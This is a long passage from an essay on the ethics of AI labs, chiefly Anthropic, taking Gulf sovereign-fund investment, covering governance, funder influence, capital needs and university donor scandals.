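The share of the funder's returns spent on wrongdoing is the hardest input to estimate, because money is fungible. If a fund promises to spend its profit from the lab only on hospitals, the government can cut its own hospital budget by the same amount and give that money to the police. If the fund pays the police directly, the government can cut their ordinary budget to match. Neither the promise nor the payment is therefore good evidence of how the profit affects police funding. The relevant figure is how much more the state spends on repression when its total income rises.

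The share of extra income that a state spends on repression may be much smaller than the share of its whole budget that goes to repression. Qatar and the UAE are rich enough to pay for as many police as their rulers want, so another million dollars may add almost nothing to repression there. A state that is short of money, or is supplying a war, could spend far more of its extra income on wrongdoing. If the UAE is arming the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, which it denies, extra income might buy more weapons for them.

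The estimate also measures money, not harm. The same $18 million could buy rifles that a militia uses to kill many people, or a new office building for a ministry. So a lab can't judge from the estimate alone whether a deal is acceptable, but it shows which facts the lab should try to find out.

### When the returns finance other AI developers

MGX also owns stakes in xAI and in OpenAI, where it has made five follow-on investments, according to Varghese. Semafor reports that QIA has invested in both xAI and Anthropic. Either fund could use a profit on Anthropic to buy more shares in Anthropic's competitors.

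Someone who thinks those competitors are racing recklessly would put the share of the fund's extra gain that goes toward harm well above 2%. If the fund in the starting example reinvested half of that gain in rival developers, they would receive $450 million, 25 times as much as the police did. But buying the lab's shares also left the fund with $1 billion less to invest in those rivals. The deal could slow the rivals at first and help them later, and which effect matters more depends on how fast AI is advancing.

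Amazon and Google stand to gain far more than the Gulf funds. Just before the offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.7 trillion, those stakes are worth roughly $250 billion and $233 billion.

The funders also earn money from Anthropic as a customer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts the computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. Much of that will cover the cost of chips, buildings and electricity, but Anthropic owes them the money whether or not its shares rise. If Google's AI work is reckless, Anthropic may contribute more to it by renting Google's computers than by selling shares in itself to Google.

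### Model access, chips and data centres

A state that wants AI for its security services needs models and the chips to run them on, and owning shares in a lab doesn't provide either. The lab or its partners could supply them in several ways, some of which leave the lab with much more control than others.

If the security services are ordinary customers, the model stays on servers run by the lab or its cloud providers. The lab can monitor how the agencies use it and close their account. It would lose that control if it handed over the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. The state could then copy the model, retrain it and run it without anyone watching. Chips have even more uses, because whoever controls them can run any available model, including the many that other developers offer for download.

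For comparison, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the software company Oracle would operate it. The project was part of a broader change in American policy. That month the Trump administration announced deals letting the UAE and Saudi Arabia import large numbers of advanced chips, potentially more than a million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials argued that closer ties would crowd China out of the region, as Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reports.

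A project like this gives a state more than shares do. A fund can easily buy other shares, but advanced chips are hard to replace because few companies design them and the American government controls their export. The data centres are also on the state's own territory, so the government could in principle seize them. American companies are supposed to operate the Stargate UAE cluster, and such data centres are meant to serve American AI firms as well as Gulf ones, so the project isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi's police have OpenAI's models.

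In his memo, Amodei opposed supplying chips and data centres to authoritarian governments but accepted their investment. The American deals weaken that distinction, because Gulf investors can now spend their profits on chips they couldn't buy before. MGX and its partners have already bought the data-centre company Aligned and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. But if export licences limit how many chips the UAE can import, a few billion dollars more won't get it many more chips.

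In some deals, both capital and technology flow to the Gulf. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The Biden administration supported that partnership while restricting chip exports, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. So officials who worried about Gulf states' access to chips were willing to allow much closer cooperation than a sale of shares, provided it came with safeguards.

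Gulf governments have made clear that they want to develop and use AI, not only profit from it. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large AI projects by state-backed bodies, particularly in the UAE. A fund that belongs to such a state may want technology as well as returns, so a lab should check the contract before accepting that an investment is "purely financial".

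### What MGX and QIA are entitled to

Outsiders know little about the terms on which MGX and QIA invested. No public document shows that either fund has a board seat, special access to Claude or a say in Anthropic's policies. MGX co-led the February 2026 round but was only one of the significant investors in May, according to a list published by GIC, another investor.

Anthropic had to publish its most important contracts when it applied to list its shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and an investors' rights agreement among the documents filed, but no separate agreement with MGX or QIA. Anthropic would probably have had to disclose a contract promising either fund technology on a large scale, but a smaller promise might not have counted as important enough.

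American rules require a company that is going public to name any shareholder with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. MGX's gain suggests a stake of 1.5% to 3%, so it could hold shares without being named. Large investors in private companies commonly receive regular financial reports and a right to buy into later funding rounds, though many of these rights end when the company goes public. It is unknown whether MGX or QIA ever received more than that, such as early briefings on unreleased models. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the terms of their investments.

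### Who controls Anthropic

Investors who buy part of a company usually get a proportional number of votes, but Anthropic has arranged things differently. Its application to list, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
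| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its public mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. It has five seats, one of them empty, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The four trustees are a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

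The co-founders decide almost everything else through their single Class F share, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A fund with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it and every other public shareholder combined.

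That protection has two gaps. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, it follows the split among Class A votes, so outside investors could decide the result. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board, but public shareholders would gain control of the general vote.

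Anthropic's seven founders may face financial pressure from their own shares as well as pressure from investors. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion at that price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust seems well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. If that is right, the structure prevents an outside funder from taking control but does less to stop Anthropic's own leaders from putting growth first.

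### The conditions on Google's and Amazon's money

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N shares generally carry no votes. They have more influence through their contracts.

Google will invest $30 billion of its promised $40 billion only if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo reports that the contract lets Google tie the $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. This is the clearest public example of a funder attaching a condition that could conflict with safety. If Anthropic found a worrying flaw in a new model and delayed its release by three months, it would lose sales. If it needed those sales to reach a target, it could also lose billions of dollars of investment.

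The strength of that pressure depends on the revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out of the published contract. If Anthropic is comfortably ahead of them, they hardly matter. Any kind of revenue counts toward them, so Anthropic could also meet them by selling a safe model to more people. But caution doesn't count toward them, and nothing public suggests that Google added a safety condition to balance them.

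Amazon's funding is partly conditional on how much chip capacity becomes available, and Anthropic has hidden those figures too. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Of that, $5 billion came under a financing arrangement capped at $20 billion, which left another $15 billion available.

Cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Those sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Even without a vote, such a company can influence Anthropic by supplying less computing power, promoting another developer's model or negotiating harder over the next contract, though it would risk hurting its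 own investment.

Lenders can have similar influence. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a "breach period" carry 13%.

No one has reported that the Gulf funds have a comparable hold over Anthropic. They don't supply its main chips or bring in nearly half of its revenue. Their most plausible source of influence is Anthropic's hope that they will invest again, which Amodei described in his memo. Now that Anthropic has listed, it can also raise money from the public, which should weaken this influence.

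### Can a funder influence a lab without votes?

Medicine offers the best-studied example of funders who seem to influence the people they pay. In a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues (2017) examined whether studies of drugs and medical devices were more likely to favour the manufacturer's product when the manufacturer paid for them. The review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had each compared company-funded studies with other studies.

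Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The four papers on harmful side effects were too few and too inconsistent to show a difference.

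The company-funded studies scored about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on *blinding* (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy research doesn't explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Sponsors may also have chosen favourable comparisons, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one, or left disappointing results unpublished. Some of the gap could be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

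The review gives good reason to think that money can bring influence without formal control. But a drug company often designs the study it pays for and has a direct interest in the result, whereas a fund with 2% of an AI lab doesn't design the lab's research and may not care what the research finds. The review is therefore better evidence about influence on the narrow set of subjects where the funder has a strong interest and the lab has room for judgement. For a Gulf state, those subjects include chip exports and how authoritarian governments use AI.

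### Anthropic's positions before and after the Gulf investments

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world, including the Gulf. Anthropic supported the rule before taking any direct investment from Gulf states. In March the company asked the government to require countries to sign government-to-government agreements before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). In April it wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "strongly supports" the rule, and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it.

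The administration scrapped the rule in May and announced the Gulf chip deals. Semafor reports that Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the rule and was by then working for Anthropic, opposed the deals. Two months later Amodei wrote the memo proposing to seek Gulf investment, and in September Anthropic named QIA as an investor.

Amodei continued to criticise chip exports after that, most notably those to China. In January 2026, a few weeks before the round that MGX co-led, he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder. The essay also warned that undemocratic governments could seize large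 data centres on their territory, though it treated this as a smaller danger than China.

On one reading, the money changed nothing. A Gulf ruler who hoped to buy Anthropic's silence would not have been pleased by a call to weaken autocracies from within. Anthropic's case for restricting chips had also been mainly about China from the start. In 2025 it supported the diffusion rule as a way to stop smuggling and win a strategic competition, and said much less about repression in the countries that would host the chips. According to Semafor, Amodei described the rule as "of less immediate concern" early that year, months before any Gulf fund invested.

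A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic kept criticising China, which doesn't fund it, but grew quieter about the Gulf autocracies that do. Being tough on China doesn't hurt its relations with investors in Abu Dhabi or Doha, who may even benefit if Chinese companies can't get chips. Its remarks about China are therefore weak evidence that it is still independent of the Gulf. The essay's warning about data centres is better evidence because it covers the kind of project that Gulf governments want, but the warning is much milder than Amodei's criticism of China.

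American policy had also changed before the investments. Once the administration scrapped the diffusion rule and approved the Gulf deals, Anthropic had less reason to keep arguing about them, and by January 2026 Washington was debating sales to China. The comparison also lacks a clear baseline, because Anthropic may have begun considering Gulf money well before the July memo, and even its earlier statements could reflect what it hoped to raise.

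This record is compatible with Gulf investors having little or no influence on Anthropic, and it gives little support to the idea that they dictate its views. If the American government proposed another large sale of chips to the UAE, Anthropic's response would be a better test. It could ask for the same safeguards it requested in March 2025, or explain why it no longer thinks they are necessary.

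## Whether the money was needed and could have been refused

A lab that could easily have raised the money elsewhere has a weak excuse for taking it from a repressive state. It lacks the proportionate reason that Catholic theologians ask for, and if the deal is judged by its outcomes, the lab gained little from it. The lab's defence is stronger if the funder could easily have invested elsewhere, because the deal then made little difference to the funder. So it matters whether Anthropic needed capital on such a scale, whether it needed any of it from the Gulf, and whether the Gulf funds needed Anthropic.

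### How much capital Anthropic needed

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to Mercer's *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). After the first year, the bills average about $116 billion a year through 2030.

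Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count. The listing raised more than the first reports suggested because its banks exercised an option on another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) puts its proceeds from the offering at $91.6 billion, and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. Of that, $12.5 billion replaces money that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised.

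The cash and the proceeds come to roughly $248 billion.

| Payments due | Amount | Share that $248 billion covers |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | $70 billion | All of it, 3.5 times over |
| By the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | 55% |
| By 2045 | $895.4 billion | 28% |

Sales have to pay for the rest. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year (*Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, The Straits Times, 2026). If sales stopped growing at that level, the company could not keep paying $116 billion a year without raising more capital. Growth had already slowed in the third quarter, when Anthropic returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). So Anthropic needs capital on this scale to carry out its plans.

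But Anthropic made those plans itself. It orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows what it will sell, and Amodei calls this "the deepest business dilemma", according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*. The total includes $213.8 billion in commitments that carry conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Contracts that a lab chose to sign don't prove that it needs the money. The lab also has to show that buying so much computing serves its purpose, and that argument again relies on the disputed premise that a careful lab does good by staying at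 the frontier.

Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised in total, so Anthropic had also used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money before it listed. If the Gulf funds had supplied $10 billion of the total, which is only a guess, Anthropic would still have had $121 billion without them. Unspent money can be useful, since a chip supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a company that has a large bank balance. But it is hard to believe that a supplier would have signed with a customer holding $131 billion and turned away one holding $121 billion.

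### How much of it came from the Gulf

The Gulf funds have taken part in every large funding round since September 2025, but neither they nor Anthropic has published how much they invested.

| Date | Amount raised | Gulf investors | Reported size of their part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA | None |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | QIA and MGX | Hundreds of millions of dollars under discussion with MGX |
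| May 2026 | $65 billion | QIA and MGX | None |
| November 2026 (listing) | About $117 billion | MGX | None |

If "hundreds of millions" means between $200 million and $900 million, MGX supplied between 0.7% and 3% of the February round. The true share may be higher, because Bloomberg was describing talks, not a signed deal, and $900 million invested in February would account for only about $3 billion of MGX's $20 billion gain. The rest must have come from other purchases or from a larger investment in February. Varghese reports that MGX already owned some Anthropic shares before that round, although according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, the only known Middle Eastern backer before then was QIA.

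Even a much larger investment from MGX would have been replaceable. Suppose MGX put in $6 billion, enough to account for its whole gain. The other investors would still have supplied $24 billion, and two days before the announcement Bloomberg's sources expected the whole round to be more than $20 billion. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the round with the investment firm Coatue, and MGX was one of five co-leads. By April, investors were offering to buy shares at more than twice the valuation that Amazon paid.

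Replacing an investor can still cost something. To attract another $900 million, Anthropic might have had to lower the price for everyone in the round. If its valuation before the new money had been 1% lower, it could still have raised $30 billion, but the new investors would have received about $280 million more in shares. The stakes of existing shareholders, mainly founders, employees and earlier investors, would have shrunk slightly, but the budget for safety research would have stayed the same. A lab that says it needed a particular funder should therefore explain whether refusing would have hurt its work or only slightly reduced its owners' wealth.

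### What Anthropic could know in 2025

Judging a 2025 decision by what happened in 2026 would be unfair. Going by AP's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $2.6 billion. When Amodei wrote the memo that July, he thought $100 billion was available in the Middle East, nearly 40 times that revenue. Nobody could have counted on investors elsewhere supplying $95 billion in two rounds within a year. If Amodei thought there was even a one-in-five chance of running short, it was sensible to start talking to Gulf investors.

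Talking to a fund doesn't oblige a lab to take its money. Anthropic could have agreed terms in principle and sold shares to QIA only if other investors left a gap. Nothing public shows that the September 2025 round had one. A defender could answer that a fund turned down in good times may not come back in bad ones, so selling QIA a small stake in 2025 kept a much larger source of money open. This is the best argument for the deal, and a reasonable one. But keeping that source open requires the lab to stay on good terms with the fund, which gives the fund the kind of informal influence that Amodei warned about.

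The insurance argument also gets weaker with each deal. By February Anthropic was raising more than twice as much as in September, from a long list of willing investors. In May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, up from $14 billion in February, and the Gulf funds were still among its investors. Uncertainty can excuse the first deal without excusing the later ones, because by then Anthropic knew much more about how easily it could raise money.

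### What the Gulf funds would have bought instead

MGX had plenty of other uses for its money. It aims to invest up to $100 billion a year, according to EnterpriseAM, so $900 million was less than 1% of its annual target. Its first fund closed $4 billion above its goal. In 2026 it was also buying shares in SpaceX, the data company Databricks, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, according to Varghese. QIA manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya, so even a $5 billion stake in Anthropic would have been under 1% of its assets. Neither fund needed Anthropic to earn a return, and their states could pay their police without it.

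MGX might have needed Anthropic to avoid missing the company that ends up dominating the industry. Only a few companies build frontier models, and EnterpriseAM describes the fund's strategy as neutral, with investments in competing companies. If OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were equally likely to dominate, a fund that owned shares in only two of them would have a one-in-three chance of missing the winner, and investing in a drug-design company wouldn't reduce that risk. If so, Anthropic had some bargaining power. It could have asked MGX to let it publish the terms of the investment, for example, and MGX would have had a reason to agree.

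The effect of refusing also depends on where MGX would have invested the money instead. If MGX had put another $900 million into drug design, Anthropic's rivals would have been no stronger. If MGX had offered it to OpenAI, it would have been less than 1% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in a single round, and OpenAI might have accepted it in place of someone else's money. Either way, the balance between the labs would hardly have changed.

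So the lab and the funds could each have found a substitute for the other quite easily. That lowers the lab's contribution on Lepora and Goodin's measure, but it weakens the lab's reason for taking the money just as much.

### Two labs and one investor

Labs that would rather avoid a funder may take its money because they fear their competitors will. Suppose a repressive state offers money to two labs, Alder and Birch. A lab that accepts can buy more chips and get ahead, so it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. But each acceptance also makes the state richer and gives it a larger stake in the industry. Both labs dislike this, so each of them loses 2 points per acceptance.

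If only Alder accepts, it scores 3 − 2 = 1, and Birch scores −3 − 2 = −5. If both accept, their competitive gains cancel out and each loses 2 points for each of the two acceptances, so each scores −4. The table gives Alder's score first.

| | Birch refuses | Birch accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **Alder accepts** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder scores one point more by accepting. It gets 1 instead of 0 if Birch refuses, and −4 instead of −5 if Birch accepts. Birch faces the same choice, so both accept and get −4, although both would get 0 if they both refused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It is roughly what Amodei meant by a "race to the bottom", and MGX's stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic match the bottom right cell of the table.

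The trap exists only if the money gives a lab a real advantage. Suppose other investors would have supplied nearly all of it anyway, so that accepting gains a lab only 1 point and takes only 1 from the other lab. If Birch refuses, Alder scores −1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If Birch accepts, Alder scores −4 by accepting and −3 by refusing. Each lab does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. Anthropic therefore can't argue both that the Gulf's share was too small to matter and that refusing it would have let competitors pull ahead.

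### Does asking for a rule excuse a lab without one?

Amodei complained that the American government had failed to stop the race for Gulf money, and then Anthropic joined the race. That isn't necessarily hypocritical. A rich woman can campaign for higher taxes while paying only what she owes, because her extra payment alone would do little and the point of the law is to make everyone pay. But a man who campaigns against slavery while owning slaves can't use this defence, because he wrongs the people he owns whether or not the law changes.

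Selling a passive stake is more like the woman's tax bill, since one lab's refusal has little effect but a rule for all labs might have a large one. Giving security services a tool for finding dissidents is more like owning slaves, because the lab would be helping to harm particular people and its support for a ban would not protect them.

The woman's defence also works only if she is sincere. A lab can show that it is sincere by promising, for instance, to take no money from a list of governments as long as its main American competitors also refuse it. If they decline, the lab can still take the money. Anthropic has taken a similar position on slowing down AI development. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as agreeing to outside evaluators whatever other labs do, but leaving the other proposed measures until the whole industry adopts them. There is no public record of Anthropic making such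 a promise about investors. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab regrets the lack of a rule or finds it convenient.

Labs could also agree to refuse the money together. They raise money repeatedly, so each could keep refusing as long as the others did, and a lab that broke the agreement would lose its benefit in later rounds. But competitors who jointly refuse to deal with an investor risk breaking American antitrust law. Labs would also struggle to check on one another, because private funding rounds reveal little about who invested how much.

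A law would avoid both problems. In the example with Alder and Birch, any fine worth more than one point would make refusing the better choice for both. American law already lets a government body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to private technical information. The committee generally cannot review purely passive stakes. Congress could extend the rules to them by requiring labs to disclose investments by foreign states, capping those investments or banning those from certain governments.

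Such a law would bind American labs but not the AI developer Mistral, which would get priority access to up to three gigawatts of computing capacity that MGX plans to develop with it in France. The Trump administration was seeking closer ties with the Gulf in 2025, so Anthropic had little reason to expect it to propose a ban. This makes it more understandable that Anthropic didn't wait for one, but it also means Anthropic couldn't treat its own restraint as a temporary measure until the government acted.

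### When a lab can say no

A lab has the most control over who invests when it issues new shares privately, because it chooses whom to approach, how much each investor may buy and on what terms. If it refuses a fund, it forgoes the fund's money, but the fund may still get a stake indirectly. The Straits Times reports that some early shareholders were marketing their Anthropic stakes through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold an asset for others. A lab that wants to keep a government out has to ask who is behind such a vehicle.

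Existing shareholders may also sell privately. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, tells its users that Anthropic treats any transfer made without its approval as void, which amounts to a veto. The lab can't justify approving a sale by saying it needs the money, because all of it goes to the seller. Its only good reason to let a repressive state buy is that blocking the sale would hurt the seller. That reason was unusually strong when the sellers were acting for FTX's customers, but it is much weaker when the seller is a venture capital fund that could accept a slightly lower bid.

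Although the listing was public, the sellers had to choose among buyers because demand exceeded supply. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion before the banks took their extra shares. It warns that the orders weren't binding and that fund managers ask for more than they want because they expect to get less. But if only a quarter of the demand was real, it still came to nearly $125 billion. The Straits Times' sources say that bankers told investors Anthropic would put its existing backers first. MGX was an existing backer and bought more shares. Anthropic could probably have left it out and still sold every share at the same price.

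That control ended when trading began on 19 November. Purchases on the exchange need no permission from Anthropic and bring it no money, so it is no longer accepting funding from the buyers. It can still refuse to give a shareholder special access or information, and keep criticising the government that owns the fund.

### Before and after November 2026

Until the listing, the Gulf funds could become direct shareholders only with Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic is still responsible for the decisions it made, including any part it had in giving MGX shares in the offering. It can't easily undo them, because buying back MGX's shares at the market price would give Abu Dhabi a profit of billions of dollars in cash.

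Anthropic is much less responsible for purchases of its shares on the exchange, because it doesn't know about those sales and gets nothing from them. It did choose to list, knowing that it would lose its veto over buyers, but if that made it responsible for whoever buys, the same would be true of every listed company. Gladden's distinction between keeping what strangers give and asking for money fits the case better than a rule that holds companies responsible for all their buyers.

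A listed company can still ask a particular investor for money. On the day the offering closed, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies it had picked, and it could make a similar private sale to a state's fund next year. It would be choosing its funder, as it did in 2025, but with far more cash and many other buyers on the stock market. Needing the money was a serious reason to accept QIA's investment when Anthropic was small, but it would be a very weak reason for a sale like this.

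## Scandal: what accepting the money leads others to do

A fund that makes no profit on its shares in a lab can still gain from being seen as an owner. Its chairman can tell other companies that a lab known for its principles took the fund's money. People may then think better of him and of the state he serves. Other labs may relax their rules about investors. The public may decide that the state's repression can't be very serious if respectable companies do business with it. Legislators may stop believing the lab's warnings about authoritarian governments.

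Theologians use "scandal" to mean conduct that leads others to do wrong. Accepting the money is scandal in this sense when it leads other labs to relax their rules. The other effects of accepting it matter because they can help the state or weaken the lab's safety work. All of these effects are harder to measure than profit, and the best records of them come from universities and museums whose donors embarrassed them.

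### Epstein's gifts to MIT

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in 2008 to two felonies, including procuring a minor for prostitution. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later hired a law firm to find out why it had gone on taking his money. The firm's *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) records ten gifts between 2002 and 2017, totalling $850,000. All but $100,000 arrived after the conviction, and most of that later money went to the Media Lab, a research centre run by Joi Ito.

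In June 2013 MIT's head of fundraising, Jeffrey Newton, planned to return $100,000 that Epstein had given the lab. Ito objected and suggested ways to disguise the source of the money. Newton and two other senior officials, who knew about Epstein's sex offences, then agreed to keep it and to accept more gifts if they were anonymous, fairly small and free of conditions. They hoped to protect MIT's reputation and to stop Epstein from using the university to clean up his own.

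Epstein ignored the condition about publicity. His websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation issued a press release about a gift for art restoration that he had never made. He also visited the campus at least nine times and gained standing with the academics he met, which keeping his donations anonymous could not prevent. Ito kept seeking larger sums from him, including $12 million for a fellowship programme, but never received them. Meanwhile, Epstein put $1.25 million into Ito's private ventures, more than he ever gave to MIT.

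The lawyers found that the officials had acted in good faith and broken no rule, since MIT had no policy on controversial donors. They still called the decision a serious error of judgement that had badly damaged the MIT community. The total may understate what Epstein brought in. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, newly released files confirm an anonymous $5 million gift to the Media Lab from the financier Leon Black's family foundation, and appear to confirm that Epstein was involved.

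While Newton was deciding what to do, a Media Lab employee argued that MIT should accept Epstein's money because Harvard had. Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026) reports that Harvard had barred his donations after his guilty plea, which the employee seems not to have known. One of the first things MIT's officials read about Epstein was a press release in which his own foundation boasted of his earlier gifts to Harvard and left out his conviction. So Harvard's earlier acceptance was still an argument for taking his money five years after Harvard had changed its mind, while its refusal had no such influence because people at MIT hadn't heard of it. The record doesn't establish that the argument changed the result, and Ito's lobbying probably mattered more.

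### Lessig's case for anonymity

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito's, knew about the gifts at the time and approved of them. *The ethics of accepting ‘anonymous’ donations from bad actors* (2019) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's summary of the reasoning, which is that an anonymous gift moves money from a bad person to a good use, and the donor gains no prestige because the public never hears about it.

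Lessig set out the argument in an essay after Ito resigned in September 2019. He sorted donors into four types. The first, according to Philanthropy Daily, was people who got rich by doing nothing but good. Further down the list were convicted criminals and people whose wealth he called "blood money". He wanted universities to accept gifts from these two groups only anonymously, if at all. Critics treated the secrecy around Epstein's gifts as a moral failing, but Lessig wrote that he saw it as "exactly the opposite", according to Köver and Fanta's *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*.

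Lessig was right that publicity is part of what many donors pay for, so a university that withholds it gives the donor less for his money. But secrecy also hides the gift from the people most likely to object to it. Santa Clara University's analysis of the case criticizes Ito for relying on his private reasoning instead of a process that others could test. Secrecy also left Epstein free to boast about his gifts, while MIT couldn't contradict him without admitting that it had taken them.

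Lessig came to think that MIT should have refused the money. *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* explains that he sued the *New York Times* over a headline implying otherwise, because his essay had called taking the money a mistake "even if anonymous". He thought the secret was likely to hurt people if it came out, because staff at the lab, perhaps including survivors of abuse like Lessig himself, would learn that a sex offender had helped pay for their work. The philosopher Kate Manne objected that the essay never mentioned the girls Epstein had abused. Her objection exposes a gap in Lessig's reasoning, because if the only harm comes from discovery, a perfectly kept secret would make the gift acceptable, and Epstein's victims might reasonably disagree.

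Anonymous funding is even less suitable for an AI lab than for a university, because an investor may get much more for its money than a donor does. If a lab hid a state's investment, outsiders couldn't tell whether the state had bought a passive stake or access for its security services.

### The Gaddafi foundation and the London School of Economics

In July 2009 the London School of Economics (LSE) openly signed an agreement for £1.5 million, in five yearly payments, with a foundation run by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's dictator. He received his LSE doctorate at a ceremony the same day. When Libyans rose against his father in early 2011, it became clear that Saif was not a reformer, and the LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned that March. By then the LSE had received £300,000, according to the BBC's *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*.

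Woolf, the judge who investigated, could not establish where the money had come from (*The Woolf Inquiry*, 2011). Saif had first named BP, Shell and British Gas as the sponsors. The chairman of BP also chaired the LSE's council, but nobody told him of this claim, so he had no chance to say how unlikely it was. After the LSE signed, Saif's assistant named three different companies, all of which had or wanted contracts in Libya. The LSE's own checks found a bribery conviction at one of them. The gift may therefore have come from businesses trying to buy Saif's favour. Woolf believed that the council would have refused the money if it had heard all this.

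The council heard about the gift mainly from David Held, the professor who had asked for it and whose research centre would spend it. By the council's second discussion, Held had also joined the board of Saif's foundation. Davies pressed for a quick decision partly because Saif was beginning to expect the council to accept.

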